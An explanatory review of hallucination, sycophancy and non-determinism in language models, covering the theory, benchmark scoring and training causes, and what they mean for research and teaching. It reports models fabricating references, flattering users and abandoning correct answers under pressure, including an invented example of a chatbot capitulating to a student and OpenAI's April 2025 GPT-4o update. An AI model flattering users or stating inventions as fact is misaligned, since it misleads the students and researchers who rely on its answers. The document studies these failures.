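# Sycophancy, Hallucination and Non-Determinism in Language Models: Evidence and Consequences for Research and Teaching

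## The three weaknesses and the academic work they affect

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and researchers, teachers and students use them to find literature, label data, criticise drafts, explain concepts and mark essays. Three weaknesses affect this work. Models state falsehoods as fact (hallucination), they tailor answers to what the user seems to believe or want (sycophancy), and they can give different answers when asked the same question again (non-determinism).

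### How a language model produces text

Language models generate text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. In Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The most probable next word is "all", at 0.44, and the second most probable is "the", at 0.33. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text, so an early pick affects everything after it.

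There are two basic ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "the" would follow about a third of the time. Most services sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The program divides each score *u* by the temperature τ before the conversion:

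p(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

Low temperatures widen the gaps between scores and high ones shrink them, as Jurafsky and Martin's example shows.

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

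At temperature zero, the program takes the most likely token, which in principle makes the output repeatable. But Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs, and the causes lie in the hardware and software that run the model. Many current models do not offer the setting at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off. Pozo Ramos's glossary entry *temperature*, updated in October 2026, notes that Anthropic rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers who used to set the temperature to zero for repeatability cannot do so with these models.

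The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, mostly from the web. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Truth affects this penalty only through what people have written. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The last stage, preference training, pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies and training makes replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely. This stage helps to make the model a useful assistant, but it can also teach the model to agree with users, since people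 often rate agreement highly.

### Hallucination: error stated as fact

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tests that reward a guess over "I don't know".

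The invented dissertation titles are fabricated references, meaning citations to works that do not exist. Citing a real work with wrong details, or for a claim it does not make, can look similar on the page. A catalogue search will usually expose an invented title, but only someone who opens a cited work will notice that it does not support the claim.

Not everyone accepts the word "hallucination". Dougherty, in *Demystifying chatbot "thinking"*, a guide for instructors at Toronto Metropolitan University, argues that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process of arranging likely tokens, so a false sentence is not a special malfunction. Kalai and colleagues give the token-by-token process less weight, since people also produce one word at a time, and attribute the errors to fitting a model to language in general. The dispute changes little for someone checking a bibliography,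 but Dougherty's account explains why fluent prose is poor evidence of accuracy.

### Sycophancy: dependence on the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the user where the evidence does not warrant it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply moves towards the cue, and the move compromises independent judgement or needed correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, but comments that praise a weak draft and omit its main flaw can be sycophantic even if every sentence in them is true.

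Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as responses that match the user's beliefs in preference to the truth, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) identifies this definition as a popular one in the literature. The narrow definition is easier to test because responses can be checked against known correct answers, but the broad one is closer to the risk a researcher takes when asking a model for an opinion on an idea. The easiest form to observe is capitulation, in which the model drops a correct answer because the user objects without offering a new reason.

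In principle, a tester can detect sycophancy by changing only the user's apparent preference and checking whether the answer changes. Parikh (2026) did this in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* with 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat, in which neither option is wrong. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement that Luna was the better choice rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. But "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by about 7 points compared with a neutral question, even though both sentences reveal the same preference. A single leading question is therefore an unreliable measure of sycophancy, because the model may be responding to the wording.

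### Non-determinism: variation with nothing changed

Non-determinism means that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt and settings. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small, older models and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, the ratio was 0.24, or about seven different texts in thirty runs. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

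Those ratios count any change of wording, even a harmless one. Changes in the answer can be much rarer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports exact reruns of small open models, with greedy decoding, on 6,596 phrasings of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes flipped between right and wrong. The flips went about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy barely moved, and a study that reports only an average would miss them.

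Sensitivity to wording is different from run-to-run variation because the input changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on ranking genes from a fixed set of experimental data. Some models gave highly stable lists when the same prompt was run repeatedly, but a slightly reworded prompt produced a list with little overlap. Someone who had tested only for run-to-run agreement would have called those results reliable.

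Prompt wording does not always affect accuracy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models kept 97–99% accuracy on the American law school admission test with no added prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a constrained answer format. However, the questions stayed the same, and scores that high leave little room for variation. The gene-ranking task used borderline cases, where small influences can change the result more easily.

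A provider can also change the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes version drift, in which the provider alters how it serves the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name. Facchini had models decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. Only one of the four original models was still available under its old identifier a year later, and its preference for graduates of elite universities was about four fifths of its original size. Runs made minutes apart measure non-determinism, but differences between runs made a year apart under one name may also reflect drift.

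Researchers can reduce this problem by using a snapshot, a fixed version that a provider commits to keeping consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists only one snapshot, which has the same undated name as the model. Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 30 September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and this two months' notice is shorter than many teaching terms. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that once a closed model retires, nobody can replicate the research done on it.

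These sources of variation need different remedies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variation due to the item, the prompt wording, the repeated run, the temperature and the model. Averaging many runs of one prompt reduces run-to-run variation but not the effect of the wording. Averaging over several wordings reduces that effect, but the result still applies to only one model.

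### An invented example: what does p = 0.04 mean?

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether a p-value of 0.04 means there is a 4% chance that the null hypothesis (usually the claim that there is no effect) is true. The replies below are invented.

The right answer is no. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The probability that the null hypothesis is true also depends on how many of the tested effects are real and how often studies detect them. If there is no effect in 900 of 1,000 studies, about 45 of those 900 will still be significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the other 100 studies detect their real effects 80% of the time, they add 80 significant results. The null hypothesis is then true in 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%.

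The chatbot correctly answers no, but supports the answer with a 2011 journal article that does not exist, giving two authors and page numbers. This is a hallucination. Because it appears next to a correct explanation, a student who checks the statistics and finds them sound may also trust the reference.

The student then objects, "I'm pretty sure it does mean 4%." In its next reply, the model apologises and agrees. This is capitulation, because the student expressed confidence but gave no argument. If the student had stated a prior probability and used it to calculate a 4% probability for the null hypothesis in this study, a revised answer might have been warranted.

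A classmate sends the original question, word for word, to the same model with the same settings, and it replies "yes, roughly". The classmate did not press for that answer, so the difference between the two first replies is non-determinism. The comparison is less reliable in an ordinary chat window, because the service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. If those instructions differ, the prompts were not identical.

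Asking a model the same question again can expose some errors. If the model gives the wrong answer in 80% of runs, five runs will include at least one right answer about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and the disagreement will alert the student. Repetition won't expose an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such stable errors by drawing 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and selecting the cases in which all 15 had the same meaning as the original. As models grew larger, unstable errors became much rarer, while the number of stable ones held steady or rose slightly. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples performed at or near chance on the stable errors.

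The correct answer may also be missing when a model's repeated answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 every time.

Asking a different model is a better check on a stable error than asking the same model again. In the study by Tan and colleagues, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made stable errors. That figure comes from one pair of 2024 models, and newer pairs may share more of their mistakes. Repeating the question does little against capitulation, because the student's insistence is part of the prompt in every run. It makes more sense to start a new conversation and ask without revealing the preferred answer.

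### The academic uses at stake

The same models now solve open research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so general competence does not settle whether they are safe for a given academic use. A proof can go through a program that checks each step. A reading list or a comment on a thesis chapter has no such checker, and the person asking for it often knows too little to spot the fault. Five uses are at stake:

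- Literature search is exposed mainly to hallucination. Dougherty warns of invented sources and also of a tilt towards works that are easy to find online, and recommends the library catalogue and Google Scholar instead.
- In data coding, or model annotation, a language model labels interview passages, survey answers or other texts in place of human coders. Here non-determinism, prompt wording and model changes can alter the dataset, and with it the published result.
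- Criticism of ideas and drafts depends on the model's disagreeing when it should. Authors usually make their hopes for a draft plain, which is exactly the cue that invites sycophancy.
- Tutoring combines false explanations with agreement. Choi and Smith (2026), in *Where LLMs Fail*, point to evidence that a model is less likely to give the right answer when the student has already proposed a wrong one, so the students who most need correction may get the least.
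- Feedback and marking raise a question of fairness, since two identical essays could receive different marks. Model updates add to it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that one update of Claude Sonnet raised its score on a standard measure of marking agreement by 0.025 to 0.059, and that the next lowered it by 0.090 to 0.128. A department that marks half a cohort before such an update and half after it has in effect changed examiners.

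## Theory: why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of hallucination to explain why the chatbot in the invented example above could be right about p-values but wrong about the article it cited. They argue that a model can avoid falsehoods only if it can distinguish them from truths, that the training text gives it no way to do so for some facts, and that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment on scoring.

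The main mathematical results concern base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. The point about tests concerns the later stages of training.

### Generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

We divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and count "I don't know" as valid. We also assume that the training text contains no errors, which is generous, since real training text contains many that a model can repeat. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

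Now consider a different task, which is to label texts as valid or not. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task. It labels a text valid if the text's probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. If err_class is the share of labels it gets wrong, then

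err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.003. For a true-or-false question the ratio is at least 1 and the inequality gives no information, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's probability that lies on texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that lies there. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. If a model mislabels 10% of texts about birthdays and δ is 0.01, at least 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.01, or 18.7%, of what it generates is wrong.

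The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it has given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text made up only 1/(2|E|) of the labelling test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the labelling error. If the model labels valid texts as errors, it has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on texts below this threshold as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can together account for at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

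Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the average penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

Labelling can fail because the model is a poor fit for the task. A program that predicts each word from the previous two cannot reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Its only input is "out of" in each case, so it will be wrong at least half the time. A better model removes this kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which the model receives as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering,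 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Labelling can also fail because there is no pattern to learn, in which case a better model does not help.

### Facts that appear only once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) first analyzed facts that cannot be inferred from other facts, such as birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model whose training text lacks the date can only guess. How often it has to guess depends on how many such facts are missing from that text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from a sample. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items in the sample that have appeared exactly once.

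Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 800 concern people whose birthday appears several times and 200 concern people whose birthday appears once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, in which case the other 999 don't help recover the date. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so about 20% of new statements will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the sample. A calibrated base model generates birthdays for such people about as often as they appear in new statements, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore about 20%.

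The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many facts are missing. The model may well reproduce those 200 birthdays correctly.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover prompts and abstention. If the training data contain N examples, and each question has one correct answer chosen at random from a set of possibilities, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

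Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term accounts for chance variation in the sample. If *s* is 20%, each question has 364 wrong dates and δ is zero, the floor is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. For a thousand examples the third term is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the calculation with 1,000 statements is only an illustration. The floor is close to the highest possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate barely above *s*.

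The theorem assumes that facts are independent and random, and that each can be written in only one way. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether the relationship holds in working models. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records and varied how often the records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This less than one-for-one rise is compatible with the bound because calibration worsened at the same time.

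They then trained four small language models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies. More repetition again meant less hallucination. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination by roughly 40%. The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, hallucinated more after extra repetition late in training, and only 8–10% less after extra repetition early on. These experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination better than they support repetition as a remedy. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication.

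Two 2026 papers build on the same framework. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* uses the bound to estimate hallucination from statistics of the training text. This requires a well-calibrated model, which chat models may not be, since later training often disturbs calibration. *Innovation* illustrates how strict the original definition is with a model trained on Wikipedia, which hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Under that definition, a correct new theorem would be a hallucination. The 2025 argument is more relevant to research because it counts only falsehoods as errors.

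### Why references are a hard case

Kalai and colleagues doubt that many references appear only once in the training data, because authors publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, and other authors cite it. Models still get references wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model, because a neural network stores a list of publications less reliably than a database does.

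*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) provides evidence for this view. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. References to more highly cited papers were more accurate, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced them almost word for word. A database can reproduce a record it has received only once, so if a model can do this only for papers that are widely cited, rarity alone cannot explain its errors. However, citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in the training text, and the study covers one model and one field.

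The parts of a reference also differ in difficulty. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names improved only at around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary text, but rarely give its volume or page numbers outside a reference list. The model seems to supply a year that is typical of the topic.

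A paper's fame can itself cause errors when other well-known papers resemble it. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow's team. Goodfellow did write two highly cited papers with similar titles, but neither has that subtitle. A reader who knows the field would recognise the authors and the topic, which are the parts most likely to be right, and could easily accept the rest.

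This helps explain the chatbot's mixed answer about p-values. Thousands of texts explain p-values, and the explanation follows a pattern that a model can learn. The volume and page numbers of one article follow no such pattern, and few texts repeat them.

### Marking that rewards guessing

Developers can train a base model to say "I don't know", and later training reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists partly because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In their 2025 survey of ten popular tests, nine used right-or-wrong marking, and the tenth could score "I don't know" below an answer that contained hallucinations.

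Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, giving that answer scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 points on average. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the answer with a 60% chance scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

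More generally, if the chance of being right is *p* and an error costs *L* points, the average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Some exams for people, such as India's JEE entrance exam, already deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

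Marking answers only as right or wrong can give the higher score to the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues used the same test to see whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard. They had each of four leading models from late 2025 answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The table gives average scores with and without this check, first under ordinary marking and then with a prompt that explained how abstentions would score. Kalai and colleagues set the credit for abstaining to be equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors.

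| Model | Ordinary marking | Ordinary marking, with check | Stated one-point penalty | Stated one-point penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model. It still lowered every model's score under ordinary marking, but raised every score when there was a stated penalty for wrong answers.

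Stating the penalty also helped by itself. With a one-point penalty for errors and no check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it explained the scoring. A researcher can therefore reduce guessing somewhat by telling a model the penalty for errors. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they did worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

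The experiment is good evidence that the choice of score changes which version of a model looks better. Neither the proof nor the experiment shows whether developers would release more cautious models if the popular tests changed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts, so good behaviour under stated penalties may not carry over to ordinary use.

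### What abstention and retrieval change

A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The floor does not rule this out, because such a model abstains far more often than its training text does, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and abstains on everything else. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) also cover models that never hallucinate. The theorem therefore applies to models that imitate their training text closely, and a developer can train a model to imitate it less closely.

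A model that doesn't hallucinate must therefore be badly calibrated in the theorem's narrow sense, which compares the model's output with the training text. The model could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, in which its confidence matches how often it is right.

Retrieval gives the model a document to work from, so its accuracy depends less on how often a fact appeared in training. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful. It also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters, where the model already has the information it needs.

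In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and lead author of each of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 83.6% of the details right, left out 10.1% and invented 1.8%. Because each reference has many details, only 50.9% of references were entirely correct.

The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. Search quality seems to matter too. In their data, GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for papers from 2026, although its training data predate both groups. When the models revised their references against publishers' records, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. This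 fits the suggestion by Kalai and colleagues that references are better kept in a database.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They accept that no model will answer every question correctly, since some questions have no available answer.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, where a computer program could in principle produce both. They prove that no model can learn every function that a computer can calculate. Using a diagonal argument, they list all the possible models and define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's,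 and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues define hallucination differently from Kalai and colleagues. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer, including "I don't know", so abstaining cannot help, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response. The Kalai definition is more useful to someone compiling a bibliography, who loses little when a model fails to find a source but may publish an error if it invents one.

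The diagonal argument also does not show how often a model will fail, since a single wrong answer is enough to prove its conclusion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the unavoidable failures can be too rare to matter in practice. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends inevitability on the different grounds that a model in use will meet situations its training did not cover. This is closer to a researcher's situation, since researchers often ask about recent or obscure work.

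Other arguments concern whether a model can catch its own errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the proof by Xu and colleagues that a model cannot eliminate hallucination by internal means alone, such as reasoning step by step. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a related argument by Banerjee and colleagues, which reduces the detection of hallucinations to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve that problem in general. Both arguments rule out a perfect check for every possible question, but a reader can still confirm in a library catalogue that a particular article exists, or verify a particular proof with a proof checker.

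## Theory: why training makes models side with the user

Tests that reward guessing help explain why models state falsehoods. A common explanation of sycophancy is similar. It holds that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that preference training passes this preference on through a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. There is evidence for this explanation, but several studies from 2026 show that models can also become sycophantic in other ways.

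### From ratings to agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did much to establish this explanation. They found that five assistants of the time wrongly admitted mistakes, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. To find a cause, they examined data released by Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They labelled features of the replies and used a regression to see which predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other features. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

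But people who reward agreement may be rewarding a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets of human preferences, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

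Even a small bias in the ratings can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. A standard reward model gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that

p(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose a reply that agrees over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the correction. In the idealised case, preference training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

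new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β*r*)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the model agreed with the false belief in 20% of its replies before this training, it will agree in 27% when β is 1 and in 46% when β is 3. If it agreed in 1% beforehand, it will agree in only about 3% when β is 3. Training amplifies the sycophancy a model already has, so it adds little when the model reliably corrected the error beforehand.

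Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several replies from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, and these reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts.

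Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement to accuracy because an agreeing reply feels more supportive or because the raters share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but this is a conjecture. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false claim. They prove that it is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

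### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A prominent example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

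The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' ratings probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

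OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Like the training signal, the trial relied on approval, which does not show whether an answer is better or just more flattering.

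OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delay. Its explanation fits the theory, but several changes arrived at once and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed. Researchers using GPT-4o that week had no warning, because OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle and did not announce it.

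### Training a model to be warm

A finished assistant can become more sycophantic without any further preference training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained GPT-4o and four open models to sound warmer. They first had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer, instructing it to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

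The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must describe the worse cases.

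Sycophancy accounts for only part of this loss. The 7.43-point gap appeared on plain questions, which contained no user opinion to agree with, so by subtraction the false beliefs added about 4 points.

The controls make it likely that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models gave shorter answers, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the extra errors.

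Asking for warmth in a system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. A teacher who prompts a tutor to be friendly may therefore make it somewhat less accurate. But all five models had already been trained as assistants, so warmth training may have strengthened a tendency they already had.

### When sycophancy appears during training

To find out when the tendency begins, researchers need copies of a model from each stage of training, which few developers release. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models for which such copies exist, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, after preference training, and in its final form. The table gives the percentage of replies that were sycophantic on three tests: whether the model abandons a correct answer after rebuttals, whether it agrees with the user's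 opinions, and whether it validates the user or avoids challenging them when giving advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
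| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The large jump on advice came during supervised fine-tuning. The largest late rise was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check and therefore uses no human ratings.

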